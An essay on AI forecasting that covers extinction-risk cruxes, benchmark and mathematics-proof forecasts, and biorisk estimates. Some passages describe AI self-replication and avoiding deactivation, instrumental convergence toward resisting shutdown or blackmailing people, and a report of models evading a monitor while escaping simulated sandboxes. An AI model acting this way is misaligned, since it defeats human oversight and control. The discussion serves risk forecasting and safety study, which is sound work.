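The first crux in the table brought the two sides together more than any other. It was whether METR (then called ARC Evals) or a similar project will conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models can plan their own replication, acquire resources and avoid deactivation "in the wild". Blake and Yael, the pair of opponents in the middle of the ranking, gave forecasts of 0.2% and 22.9%, a gap of 22.7 percentage points. If the evaluators reach that conclusion, Yael's forecast would rise to 30.5% and Blake's to 0.22%, widening the gap to about 30 points. If they do not, Yael's would fall to 19.4% and Blake's would barely change, narrowing the gap to about 19 points.

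Blake gave the finding a 15% chance and Yael gave it 31.5%, which the researchers combined into 22%. Weighting the two outcomes by that probability gives an expected gap of about 21.7 points, one point less than before. The published estimate, which uses a logarithmic scale, is that resolving the crux would remove 5.35% of the disagreement.

Even that one-point narrowing depends on putting the probability of the alarming result at 22%. At Yael's own 31.5%, the expected gap is still 22.7 points, because Yael does not expect to end up with a lower forecast on average. At Blake's 15%, it is 20.9 points. Most of the expected convergence comes from the sceptic's prediction that the alarming result won't occur and that the other side will then become less worried.

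The conditional forecasts may also be unreliable. One question described two AI-caused disasters, the second worse than the first. Concerned participants' median estimate of the risk if this happened was 37% when they spent ten minutes on the question, but 17% when they spent about an hour on a nearly identical version. They also expected new AI policies to change their estimates little, yet three of them lowered their estimates during the study because of the political response to AI. People may therefore not know what would change their minds, so a list of cruxes built from their answers could miss the ones that matter.

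### What the two sides disagree about underneath

Both groups expected AI to outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant domains of cognitive work by 2100. The sceptics gave this a 90% probability and the concerned group 88%. They disagreed much more about when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future. The median concerned participant expected this by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450.

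The groups also gave probabilities for a broad set of bad outcomes, which included extinction, the loss of half the population, and average life satisfaction below 4 out of 10:

| When a bad outcome from AI first occurs | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not in the next 1,000 years | 60% | 70% |

Over a thousand years the two groups' totals are similar, so part of the dispute is about timing. But the totals are similar partly because they combine different outcomes. Before 2100, nearly all of the sceptics' probability is on misery or mass death short of extinction, whereas the concerned group put 12% on AI intentionally causing extinction, against the sceptics' 0.02%. The groups also disagree about catastrophes that some people would survive. The concerned group's median probability of AI killing more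 than 60% of humanity within five years was 32%, and the sceptics' was 1%.

The sceptics' strongest argument starts from how slowly the physical world changes. The last few difficult tasks can take a long time, as they did with self-driving cars, and an AI that wanted to kill everyone would need robots, factories and time, during which people would notice and respond. Extinction by 2100 would require systems far beyond today's, a goal that favours killing people, the failure of every safeguard, and success against a species spread over the whole planet. The absence of any one of these would prevent it. Several sceptics added that elaborate theories about the future have a bad record, and that theoretical arguments can show that AI might seek power without showing that it probably will. Violence and deception also have downsides for an AI, and Blake pointed out that people kill cockroaches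 in their kitchens but have never tried to exterminate them.

The concerned group took as its precedent the large mammals that disappeared from most continents after humans arrived, though humans did not hate them. The group argued that an AI with almost any ambitious goal has reason to gather resources and avoid being switched off, a tendency known as instrumental convergence, and that people compete for those resources and can switch it off. Even without robots, it could pay or blackmail humans to do physical work. The group also expected progress to speed up once AI can do AI research, which would make the slow adoption of past technologies a poor guide. Wesley, one of the group, denied that the argument was long or convoluted, saying that companies are trying to build something that could kill everyone if it wanted to, are making progress, and don't know how to control what it would want.

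METR's 2026 finding that AI progress had roughly doubled in speed supports the step about AI research. It is much weaker evidence about factories, institutions or an AI's goals, where most of the sceptics' doubts lie.

The two groups also put the burden of proof in different places. Sceptics multiplied the probabilities of the steps that lead to extinction, while Teshi, a concerned participant, multiplied the probabilities of the things that must go right for humanity to survive. Five independent steps at 50% each give about 3%, whether they lead to extinction or survival, so this method can't settle which outcome should be the default. One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary noticed that the sceptics' list of the other side's arguments left out the argument that survival depends on many things going right, which is the clearest sign of a gap in their understanding of the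 other side.

Another reader suggested that the concerned group relies on theory because it predicts a break with the past and so must explain why the past is no guide. A third replied that this explains why the group relies on theory but doesn't make its arguments more reliable, and that a complicated argument's failure to persuade people with good forecasting records should count heavily against it. This last point is convincing only if those people's forecasting skill extends to this kind of question, which the XPT could not show.

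Both sides used more than one kind of reasoning. One concerned participant used a base-rate argument, lowering their estimate from 22.9% to 17.5% after learning that humans' record with other human species was less bleak than they had believed. Choosing the reference class is the harder problem, because humanity's survival through earlier technologies and the fate of species that met a more intelligent competitor imply very different probabilities.

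### Letting experts draw the tree

The forum essay *All forecasting is conditional forecasting* objects that people who disagree often see the world differently, and that a shared list of conditional questions can miss those differences. The institute had also tested a method that starts from each expert's own view of the world. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) asked experts to produce simplified Bayesian networks, diagrams in which the probability of each event depends on which earlier events happened.

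Suppose an expert puts the risk at 10%. They think there is a 20% chance of a warning event by 2030. The risk would be 30% if it happened and 5% if it didn't. They can then split the warning branch again. If governments are equally likely to respond well or badly, the 30% might divide into 15% with a good response and 45% with a bad one. The resulting tree shows how the answers to several questions combine. The adversarial collaboration never asked what people would believe if two or three cruxes came true together, so it could not rule out that several cruxes together would narrow the disagreement much more than any one alone.

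The study ran from May 2022 to October 2023 with 21 AI experts and a group of skilled generalist forecasters. Its final question was whether AI would reduce the human population below 5,000 before 2100. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024), a public series of forecasting questions, includes the four indicators that the study found most informative. They are whether AI causes an "administrative disempowerment" before 2030, whether revenue from deep learning doubles every two years from 2023 to 2030, whether someone shuts down an AI system for seeking power before 2050, and whether an AI catastrophe occurs before 2050 and the response is insufficient.

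A similar question about shutting down a power-seeking AI ranked fourth among the sceptics' 2030 cruxes, so two different methods picked out the same kind of event. Two of the four indicators, however, may not resolve until 2050. Events close to the catastrophe are more informative about it than early ones, but they may come too late to be of much use.

### Where the cruxes stand in late 2026

Most of the 2030 questions are still open, but the one about mathematics has very probably resolved. It asked whether AI would be responsible for solving the Collatz conjecture or an unsolved problem from the Hilbert or Millennium Prize lists. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which is on both lists, came in November 2026 with the help of AI. For the question to resolve formally, a panel at Open Philanthropy has to decide whether prompts to an AI system produced the key pieces of the proof.

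The sceptics had given this a 20% chance and the concerned group 10%, so the result favours the sceptics' forecast by 2 to 1. In the XPT, by contrast, the experts did better on AI progress. Going by the 2023 forecasts, the result should hardly affect the dispute about risk, since the median concerned participant would then put the risk at 20% and the median sceptic at 0.12%. But those were ten-minute answers about something that might have happened as late as 2030, and people might react differently to seeing it three years early.

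The replication crux looks unresolved. METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026) gave a best guess that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned Anthropic models was low as of July, mainly because of the models' limited capabilities. METR would be unlikely to judge this if it believed the models could already spread and survive on their own. But the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reported that recent models, when told to escape weak simulated sandboxes, more often evaded a monitor that saw only their actions. That is still far from evading deactivation in the real world.

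There are four years left, so the concerned group does not yet have the reassurance of a "no". A "yes" could be less decisive than it sounds, because the rules let the evaluators define "effective" replication, and copying a small model to a rented server is much easier than running a frontier model on stolen specialised hardware. One sceptic, James, had already said that models might meet the criteria "only barely" and that he would not see this as a likely path to disaster.

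## Forecasts of AI progress and of the first Millennium Prize Problem solved by AI

Nearly all of the 2023 cruxes are still open, but forecasters now have answers to many shorter-range questions about what AI systems can do. For some of these, such as next year's score on a benchmark, forecasters could extend a trend, but others concerned things AI had never done and so had no trend. The best-documented of these firsts is the solution of a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven mathematical problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute has offered $1 million each since 2000.

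### Benchmark scores for 2025

Around the start of 2025, the website AI Digest asked people to forecast the coming year in AI, and 421 answered. They were not a cross-section of experts. Most had at most five years' experience in AI, and half expected machines that beat human workers at every task by 2030. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with the results:

| Benchmark | Best score at the time | Median forecast | Best score at end of 2025 |
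|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath | 2% (24% after o3) | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 55% (71.7% after o3) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% |

RE-Bench is a set of seven open-ended machine-learning problems, where a score of 0 matches the starting code's performance and 1 matches a human expert's. SWE-Bench Verified contains real problems from Python software projects, OSWorld contains simple computer tasks, and Cybench contains tasks from professional hacking competitions.

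The forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exactly right. FrontierMath was easier to forecast than it looks, because o3's jump came at about the time of the survey, and anyone who knew of it had only 16 more points to predict. The Cybench forecast was 20 points too low. Epoch AI's post attributes this to two kinds of reasoning in the explanations some forecasters left. Some said the tasks were hard but didn't extend the existing trend. Others thought companies would avoid reporting high hacking scores because these would attract scrutiny, so they were predicting what companies would publish as well as what the models could do.

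The same people did less well on questions less closely tied to benchmarks. OpenAI grades how dangerous its models are in several areas, and the respondents gave a 60% chance that the grade for cybersecurity would rise during 2025, 65% for model autonomy, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. All three rose. On the last question, many forecasters argued that models would struggle to devise truly novel threats. They were probably right, but a model could also receive the higher grade for giving meaningful help to someone with basic training.

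The largest error was in the revenue forecast. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together reached an annualised $30.4 billion, against a median forecast of $16 billion. The survey had supplied an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, when the true one at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. This explains only part of the error. Many respondents assumed that revenue would double or triple in a year, but it grew 4.8-fold from the true starting figure. Tripling that figure would have given $19.2 billion.

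### Superforecasters, experts and company leaders

Most of these respondents already expected fast progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, looked at a wider range of people over the 18 months to October 2026. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd's rule of thumb is that what the leaders said would happen in six months took six to 18 months.

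Two of Todd's own forecasts were too low. In August 2025 he joined the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a group of more than 330 experts and 60 superforecasters that the Forecasting Research Institute surveys in regular waves. The institute also puts the same questions to members of the public. Todd predicted that the best FrontierMath score would be 32% at the end of 2026, higher than most of the panel predicted. The best score was 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, he predicted 23% by the end of 2026, again above average, and models reached 53% a year early.

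He gives two reasons. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last, so he often made forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also failed to appreciate that steady progress can multiply a low score instead of adding to it. A benchmark score that doubles from 2% to 4% in six months may later double from 10% to 20% in the same amount of time, but a forecaster who expects another two-point gain will predict 12%.

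AI Digest's respondents forecast 40% on FrontierMath for the end of 2025, which was much closer to the actual result than most LEAP forecasts, even though they answered about eight months earlier. Their general expectation of fast progress does not fully explain their accuracy, because respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 were no more accurate than those who expected them later.

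The scoring is a limited test of who forecasts well. Almost every miss happened because AI improved faster than it had before, so someone who is always bullish would have looked good over these 18 months and bad in a slowdown. Forecasters did not underestimate everything. Todd and most others correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and his forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading companies by the end of 2026 may prove too high.

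Still, the result for company leaders matters, because outsiders have good reason to discount the claims of people who raise money by promising fast progress. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported that the vast majority of the panel's forecasts fell far short of the leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence. So far, outsiders have discounted the leaders' claims about capabilities and revenue too heavily.

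### Time horizons at 50% and at 80%

Besides the 50% time horizon, METR reports an 80% horizon, the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time. Models fail more often on longer tasks, so the 80% horizon is always shorter, and forecasts of the two can seem inconsistent if readers confuse them. In December 2025, the median forecast in Manifold's play-money market *Best AI time horizon by August 2026, per METR?* was about nine hours for the best 50% horizon among models released by the end of August. A few months later, LEAP's median expert expected an 80% horizon of 3.4 hours at the end of 2026.

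That second forecast comes from the panel's eighth wave, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the medians:

| Forecast of the 80% time horizon | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours |
| Year it reaches 8 hours | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |

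The record 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey wave opened. On 8 May, while the survey was still running, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which had an 80% horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. Models had then made most of the progress expected for the year, with more than seven months left. Todd had predicted six hours for the end of the year and in October thought that was on track.

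The experts had, in effect, extended the old trend. An increase from 1.5 hours to 3.4 is log₂(3.4/1.5) = 1.18 doublings. Over the 255 days from 20 April to the end of December, that is one doubling every 216 days, or about seven months, which was METR's estimate of the doubling time for 2019 to 2025.

Their longer-range forecast implied much slower progress than that trend. At seven months per doubling, a record of 3.1 hours in May 2026 would reach eight hours in about February 2027. Going from 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 to eight hours in 2030, as they forecast, takes 1.23 doublings in three to four years, or one every two and a half to three years. The superforecasters' answers imply one every 10 to 20 months. Both groups therefore expected progress to slow down soon after 2026, and the experts expected it to slow down drastically. A forecaster who expects the trend to hold for eight months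 and then slow down needs an argument for the change, and there may be good ones, such as limits on computing power.

The superforecasters expected faster progress on time horizons than the experts did, the reverse of the pattern in the XPT. They had also raised their forecasts of AI's impact more over the previous nine months. LEAP had twice asked how large that impact would be by 2040, on a ten-level scale where 7 is the technology of a decade and 8 the technology of a century. Among people who answered both times, the superforecasters' mean rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06, which roughly halved the gap between the groups.

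### Forecasts of a first in mathematics

By 2025 mathematicians had solved only one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, the Poincaré conjecture. AI had solved none, so forecasters had no trend to extrapolate. Many people still gave numerical forecasts, but the questions they answered differed in important ways.

LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) asked for the probability that AI would "solve or substantially assist in solving" a Millennium Prize Problem by 2027, 2030 and 2040. Assistance counted as substantial only if five specialist mathematicians judged the AI's contribution to be original, important and probably impossible to produce without AI. Between 18 August and 15 September 2025, 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public answered. The experts' median forecasts were 10%, 20% and 60%. For 2030, a quarter of the experts gave at least 50% and another quarter gave 10%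 or less.

One of the superforecasters, Dan Mayland, explained his answers in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. He gave 2% for 2027, 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040.

The forecasting platforms set a stricter standard for the AI's role. Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) also requires publication in a peer-reviewed journal. Manifold's *Will Artificial Intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem before 2030?* requires the AI to produce the complete argument, with no mathematical insight from people, and accepts either a peer-reviewed paper or the Clay Mathematics Institute's approval. By contrast, Manifold's *Will AI solve one of 129 major mathematical conjectures before year X?* dates a solution from the day someone posts a valid proof, though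 mathematicians must later accept it.

| Forecaster and date | What has to happen | Deadline | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, January 2025 | Independent AI solution in a journal | Before 2030 | 39.3% |
| Manifold, July 2025 | AI's own proof, in a journal or approved by Clay | Before 2030 | 31% |
| Metaculus, August 2025 | Independent AI solution in a journal | Before 2030 | 26.8% |
| LEAP experts, Aug–Sept 2025 | AI solves or substantially assists, and Clay approves | By 2030 | 20.4% |
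| LEAP superforecasters, Aug–Sept 2025 | AI solves or substantially assists, and Clay approves | By 2030 | 20.5% |
| Dan Mayland, for LEAP | AI solves or substantially assists, and Clay approves | By 2030 | 40% |
| Manifold, December 2025 | AI proof of any of 129 conjectures | Before 2030 | 43% |
| Metaculus, June 2026 | Independent AI solution in a journal | Before 2030 | 26.5% |

Metaculus forecasters became less confident as the event approached. However, fewer than 20 people had answered that question at each of the three dates, so a few newcomers could have moved the number. A busier Metaculus question, *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* (isinlor, 2020), had attracted 230 forecasters by November 2025, and they gave AI a 38% chance of being the next solver. At the time, a separate Metaculus question had a median date of September 2031 for the next solution by anyone.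 If who solves the next problem is independent of when it is solved, AI had a 0.5 × 0.38 = 19% chance of solving it by September 2031, close to LEAP's answer.

Forecasts on Metaculus were not all consistent. On an older question that had closed, *Will another Millennium Prize Problem be solved before 2028?*, 182 forecasters put the chance of a solution by anyone at 58%.

AI researchers had been far more sceptical. In a December 2024 survey that Todd cites, more than 1,000 of them gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving an unsolved problem of this kind. Todd gave a 7% chance by December 2027.

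### Two proofs in eleven weeks

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented a solution to one of the six remaining problems. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and the question was whether motion that starts smooth must stay smooth. OpenAI's system proved that it need not, because a smooth force acting on a fluid at rest can produce a vortex whose speed grows without limit in a finite time. The company also released a version of the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step.

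OpenAI had been training a new model since 28 August. On 1 September its staff heard a rumour that someone had resolved two Millennium Prize Problems, and they set the model to work on all six. About 100 agents first settled a related question about fluids without viscosity, and the result persuaded the staff to concentrate on Navier–Stokes. A group of about 10,000 agents had the proof on 5 September, 88 hours after the first agents started. The rumour, which was wrong, concerned the mathematicians Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, who had solved a different version of the question about fluids without viscosity.

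Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November, produced with Anthropic's model Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, tightly limits how much the number of primes can differ from a standard estimate. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), the proof is about 17 million lines of code long, and two organisations that maintain Lean and its mathematical library endorsed it the next day.

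Few people expected this even in 2026. In February, traders in Manifold's *Will a Human or AI model solve the Riemann hypothesis by 2028?* gave a 75% chance of no proof, 20% of a proof by humans and AI together, and 3% of a proof by AI alone. That market required publication in a prestigious journal, and only 16 people had traded in it. In June, traders in another Manifold market, listed by Coinrithm, gave AI a 41.9% chance of resolving the hypothesis before 2035. Häggström (2026), in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*, notes that the mathematician Terence Tao suggested 2050 about a month before the announcement, and that Metaculus' central estimate was 2035 days before it.

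### What separated the high forecasts from the low ones

LEAP asked its panel members to explain their forecasts. Those who gave high probabilities often cited Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. In January 2025 he said that his company and a team of mathematicians were "close to solving" one of the problems and might do so within a year or a year and a half. Press reports later identified the problem as Navier–Stokes. Those who gave low probabilities mostly either didn't mention his statement or dismissed it as corporate talk. One cited the president of the Clay Mathematics Institute, who said in June 2025 that AI was very far from saying anything serious about the problems.

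Mayland called Hassabis's statement the biggest influence on his forecast. He had to decide how far to trust someone with inside knowledge and a reason to exaggerate, and he thought other panel members had given the statement too little weight. The statement could explain the whole difference between their forecasts without being strong evidence. Moving from 20% to 40% raises the odds from 1:4 to 2:3, a factor of 2.7, so Mayland would only need to think that a laboratory head is 2.7 times as likely to say such a thing when a solution is near as when it isn't.

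Hassabis was right about the problem, but his date was about two months too early and a different company solved it. His statement was better evidence about the field than about DeepMind, because several groups were using AI on the mathematics of fluids and a forecast that AI would solve the problem would be correct if any one of them succeeded.

Forecasters who gave low probabilities relied more on base rates. Mathematicians had solved one of the seven problems in the 25 years since the prize began. At that rate, the chance of another solution in the just over five years between the survey and the end of 2030 is about 19%. Mayland objected that the count should start when mathematicians first posed each problem, on average about 100 years ago. One solution in 700 problem-years, applied to the six remaining problems, gives 4%. The choice of starting date changes the estimate more than fourfold,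 and both estimates assume the pace of human mathematicians. Forecasters who gave high probabilities mostly ignored base rates or said that AI had made them obsolete. Events have supported them. At one solution every 25 years, the chance of two or more in a single year is about 1 in 1,300.

The two sides also disagreed about how to interpret benchmarks. High forecasters took AI's Olympiad gold in July 2025 as a sign that progress would continue, since computers can check mathematics and so give models clear feedback. Low forecasters replied that a Millennium problem can take a whole career, whereas Olympiad problems can be solved in an afternoon with known techniques. Some thought AI would need an entirely new architecture. Others pointed out that training a model to surpass experts is harder than training it to match them, because someone has to supply problems with gradable answers. Todd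 had shared some of this doubt and expected a wide gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new ideas, but that gap closed within about a year of the survey.

### Right about the paperwork and wrong about the event

The other main argument from forecasters who gave low probabilities was that the prize's rules delay recognition of a solution. For LEAP's question, a problem counts as solved only when the Clay Mathematics Institute says so. The institute requires publication in a qualifying outlet, a wait of at least two years, and general acceptance among mathematicians. For the Poincaré conjecture, more than seven years passed between publication and the award.

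A "yes" by the end of 2027 therefore required a solution by the end of 2025, a few months after the survey. Mayland noticed this and lowered his forecast to 2%. He described the discovery as "super satisfying", because it let him give an extreme answer that would improve his Brier score.

He will almost certainly collect that improvement. Europa Press' *Instituto Clay valorará si la solución al problema de Navier-Stokes depende* (2026) reported that the institute will not validate OpenAI's solution for at least two years, which rules out 2027. Anyone who took the 2% as a forecast about mathematics, though, would have been badly misled. These are the logarithmic scores under each reading:

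| Forecast for 2027 | If Clay's approval is what counts | If a computer-checked proof is what counts |
|---|---|---|
| Mayland, 2% | −0.02 | −3.91 |
| LEAP experts, 10% | −0.11 | −2.30 |

Mayland wins on the first reading but loses on the second. He did not think a proof was so unlikely. Under the two-year rule, his 40% forecast for 2030 implies at least a 40% chance that someone would publish a solution by the end of 2028.

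The same reasoning casts doubt on the experts' 10%. Taken literally, it means that half of them saw at least a 10% chance of a published solution by the end of 2025, which is hard to believe when their median for 2030 was only 20%. Many had probably never looked up the rule and were answering a question about mathematics. If so, the median mixes forecasts of two different events, and nobody can separate them without reading the explanations. Mayland warned that 100 people given a vague question may forecast 100 different things.

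The 2030 question could also resolve negatively, although AI solved two of the problems within 15 months of the survey. OpenAI does not intend to claim the prize. A delay as long as the one for the Poincaré conjecture would push approval of the Navier–Stokes proof past 2033. The two-year wait for the Riemann hypothesis may not have begun, because Alpöge released code and an explanation of more than 250,000 pages instead of an ordinary paper. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), published on 4 December, acknowledges that the Riemann proof has passed formal verification, but still calls for broad acceptance based on human understanding and an "unhurried" evaluation. If neither approval comes in time, LEAP's experts will get a Brier score of 0.04 for their 20% and Mayland will get 0.16 for his 40%, so the panel will be scored as more accurate.

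Rules about autonomy cause similar problems. OpenAI's staff chose which problems to pursue, moved agents between them and passed the most useful insights from one group to another. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) notes that the paper describes itself as joint work by mathematicians and AI models. Metaculus may have to decide whether that counts as "operating independently". Alpöge's part in the Riemann proof was larger. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his account, in which he steered the work to the right setting before Claude "far outpaced" him. The proof probably fails Manifold's rule against human insight, but would easily meet LEAP's standard of substantial assistance.

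Even careful forecasters can find it hard to judge whether their own predictions have failed. The METR researcher who wrote *I underestimated AI capabilities again* had also predicted that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal in 2026. In *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), the researcher describes deciding that this prediction had clearly failed, then finding the result more ambiguous.

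The remedy is to ask separately whether anyone will post a proof that passes a computer check by a given date and whether the prize committee will accept it. Manifold's market on 129 conjectures came closest to the first question. In December 2025, its traders gave a 13% chance that AI would prove one of them before 2027. That was low for such a long list, which includes the Riemann hypothesis.

### How much one outcome can show

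On the yes-or-no question of whether AI would solve a Millennium problem by 2030, the answer is yes, which favours Mayland's 40% forecast over the panel's 20% by 2 to 1. Someone who had thought the two equally good forecasters would now put the chance that Mayland is the better guide at 67%. That is a modest increase from 50%, even though the event was one of the most surprising in the history of mathematics. The panel's forecast was not necessarily a mistake, because events with a probability of 20% should happen one time in five.

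The outcome is harder to reconcile with the forecasts of the AI researchers surveyed in 2024. Their median date of 2054 implies about a 4% chance of a solution by September 2026, assuming a roughly constant chance each year. The same outcome would favor a forecaster who had given 20% over them by a likelihood ratio of 5 to 1.

As with the XPT's AI questions, the two proofs are not independent tests, since both followed from the same rise in AI's mathematical ability. There is also a selection effect, because people write about the Millennium problems for their spectacular outcome and pay less attention to unprecedented events that some forecasters expected but that did not happen. For example, a few of AI Digest's respondents thought more than 5% of Americans would name technology as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025, but the figure was about 0.6%. A fair comparison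 of methods would need a list of possible firsts drawn up in advance, and would have to count those that never happened.

### Bad method or hidden information

Forecasters may miss a jump because they reasoned badly or because they lacked facts that only a company knew. The two proofs differ in this respect.

Nobody outside OpenAI could have predicted the week of the Navier–Stokes proof, because the model that found it had been in training for only a few days when the effort began. People inside OpenAI did not foresee the proof either. "We didn't expect it to solve any," the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown said in The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026). Secret knowledge of the new model's benchmark scores gave OpenAI a reason to try and about a week's notice. That knowledge can't explain why most of the LEAP panel was too pessimistic a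 year earlier, when the model did not exist. The useful inside information at that point was Hassabis's public statement.

Forecasters had much more evidence for the Riemann hypothesis. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts that solved well-known open problems, including one on a weaker form of the hypothesis. Alpöge says the path to his own proof began with one of OpenAI's announcements that day, and he completed the proof on 16 November. Forecasters could have revised their estimates in those six weeks, but Metaculus' central estimate stayed at 2035.

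Mowshowitz points out that many Metaculus users don't keep their forecasts up to date, which partly explains the late date. A fresh poll would probably have given an earlier year, though nothing like 2026. Once the proof was out, traders with money at stake quickly raised the price on a solution to P versus NP before 2028. Forecasters also had sensible reasons for caution. Anthropic had reported earlier that Claude, when asked to prove the hypothesis, failed and improved a related result instead. AI might also have been solving only the famous problems that happened to suit it, and not the hardest ones. Someone who took those points seriously could defend a date in the 2030s, but a forecaster who had just seen hundreds of open problems solved in one day should have put far more probability on the next few months.

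Better forecasting practices would therefore have helped more with Riemann than with Navier–Stokes. A panel that answered the same question every month, about the proof rather than the prize, would have taken the October results into account. But it would still have based its forecasts on published work, while OpenAI was using a model it describes as significantly more capable than the best one it had released.

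## Forecasts of AI-enabled epidemics and the laboratory trial that tested them

A model's knowledge of virology becomes dangerous only when a person turns it into laboratory work. Forecasts of AI-enabled epidemics therefore depend on how much models know and how much that knowledge helps untrained people in the laboratory. Forecasters have predicted both, and their predictions can now be compared with results.

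### A fivefold rise in risk if a model passed a test

In July 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute published *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. (LLMs, or large language models, are the kind of AI behind chatbots.) The institute asked them for the probability that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. The experts' median estimate was 0.3%.

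Participants then answered again under thirteen different assumptions about what AI could do. The experts' median rose to 1.5% under the assumption that in the first quarter of 2026 an AI model would match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. Some of the other assumptions raised it by about as much, and the superforecasters' answers were similar. *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* gives a model-based estimate that the yearly risk of an epidemic started by a lone attacker would rise by a similar proportion, from 0.15% to 1.0%.

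The test's makers developed its 322 multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory work with 57 virologists, according to AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills*. The test focuses on troubleshooting experiments that go wrong. Beginners usually get this help from an experienced colleague, so a model that could provide it might remove one obstacle to working alone.

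Participants answered between December 2024 and February 2025, according to Wish Pittsburgh. The median participant did not expect a model to match the top team until after 2030. In a comparison run with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, the institute found that OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025. The institute's summary, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, adds that models had probably also met a second condition, giving strong answers to long-form questions about biological threats.

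The forecast was thus more than five years too late for something that was about two months away. Because the event was so close, the error came largely from underestimating how good models already were, and participants could have reduced it by trying the models then available on problems from their own work.

The experts also considered what would happen if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, a capability much closer to actual harm. Their median forecast was 1.25%. It fell to 0.4% when they also assumed that companies protected their models against jailbreaks (prompts that get around safeguards) and that the law required suppliers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. These measures would remove about nine-tenths of the risk that the capability had added (0.85 of 0.95 percentage points).

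The experts put the risk at 1.5% if AI scored highly on a multiple-choice test, and at 1.25% if AI had already enabled half of non-experts to make a virus. The difference is too small to mean much on its own, but the second condition should be far more alarming than the first. The similar answers suggest that many participants had one rough number in mind for "AI becomes dangerous in biology" and gave it regardless of the details.

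### What a conditional forecast implies about cause

The 1.5% is an estimate of the risk in 2028 given that a model has passed the test. It doesn't measure how much the test result itself adds to the risk, because a pass is also a sign of other things, such as how fast AI is improving in general.

Suppose an expert sees a 10% chance of fast AI progress, in which case the yearly risk of an epidemic is 1.6%, and a 90% chance of slow progress, in which case it is 0.2%. A model passes the test with a probability of 90% if progress is fast and 5% if it is slow. The baseline risk is 0.34%, and the conditional risks are:

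P(epidemic | pass) = (0.09 × 1.6% + 0.045 × 0.2%) / 0.135 = 1.13%

P(epidemic | no pass) = (0.01 × 1.6% + 0.855 × 0.2%) / 0.865 = 0.22%

The risk is five times as high after a pass, but in this example the test score itself does not affect the risk. If a company trained a weak model only to pass the test, the risk would not change.

The difference affects policy on the safeguards, because a government deciding whether to require DNA screening needs to know what effect the requirement would have. A country that requires screening may also supervise its laboratories closely, in which case part of the fall from 1.25% to 0.4% would come from the supervision. Or it may have introduced the requirement after a frightening incident, in which case the danger is greater than usual and the fall understates the effect of screening. Most participants probably imagined the measures causing the reduction,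 since people tend to interpret such questions that way, but the probabilities alone are not enough to confirm this.

The averaging rule from the work on cruxes applies here. If the baseline is 0.3% and the risk after a pass is 1.5%, the chance of a pass by early 2026 is at most 20% (0.3/1.5). That fits with participants who expected a pass after 2030. It also means that the 0.3% was mainly a forecast for a world in which no model passed soon. Once o3 had passed, anyone who accepted the experts' answers should have moved to 1.5% or higher, since o3 passed almost a year earlier than the question assumed.

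The forecast did not change with a later panel. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports a survey that the institute began after August 2025, at least four months after o3's result. The 77 respondents gave a median probability of 0.3% for a human-caused outbreak in 2028. Their question was slightly broader because it also counted outbreaks that caused fewer than 100,000 deaths but did $1 trillion of damage.

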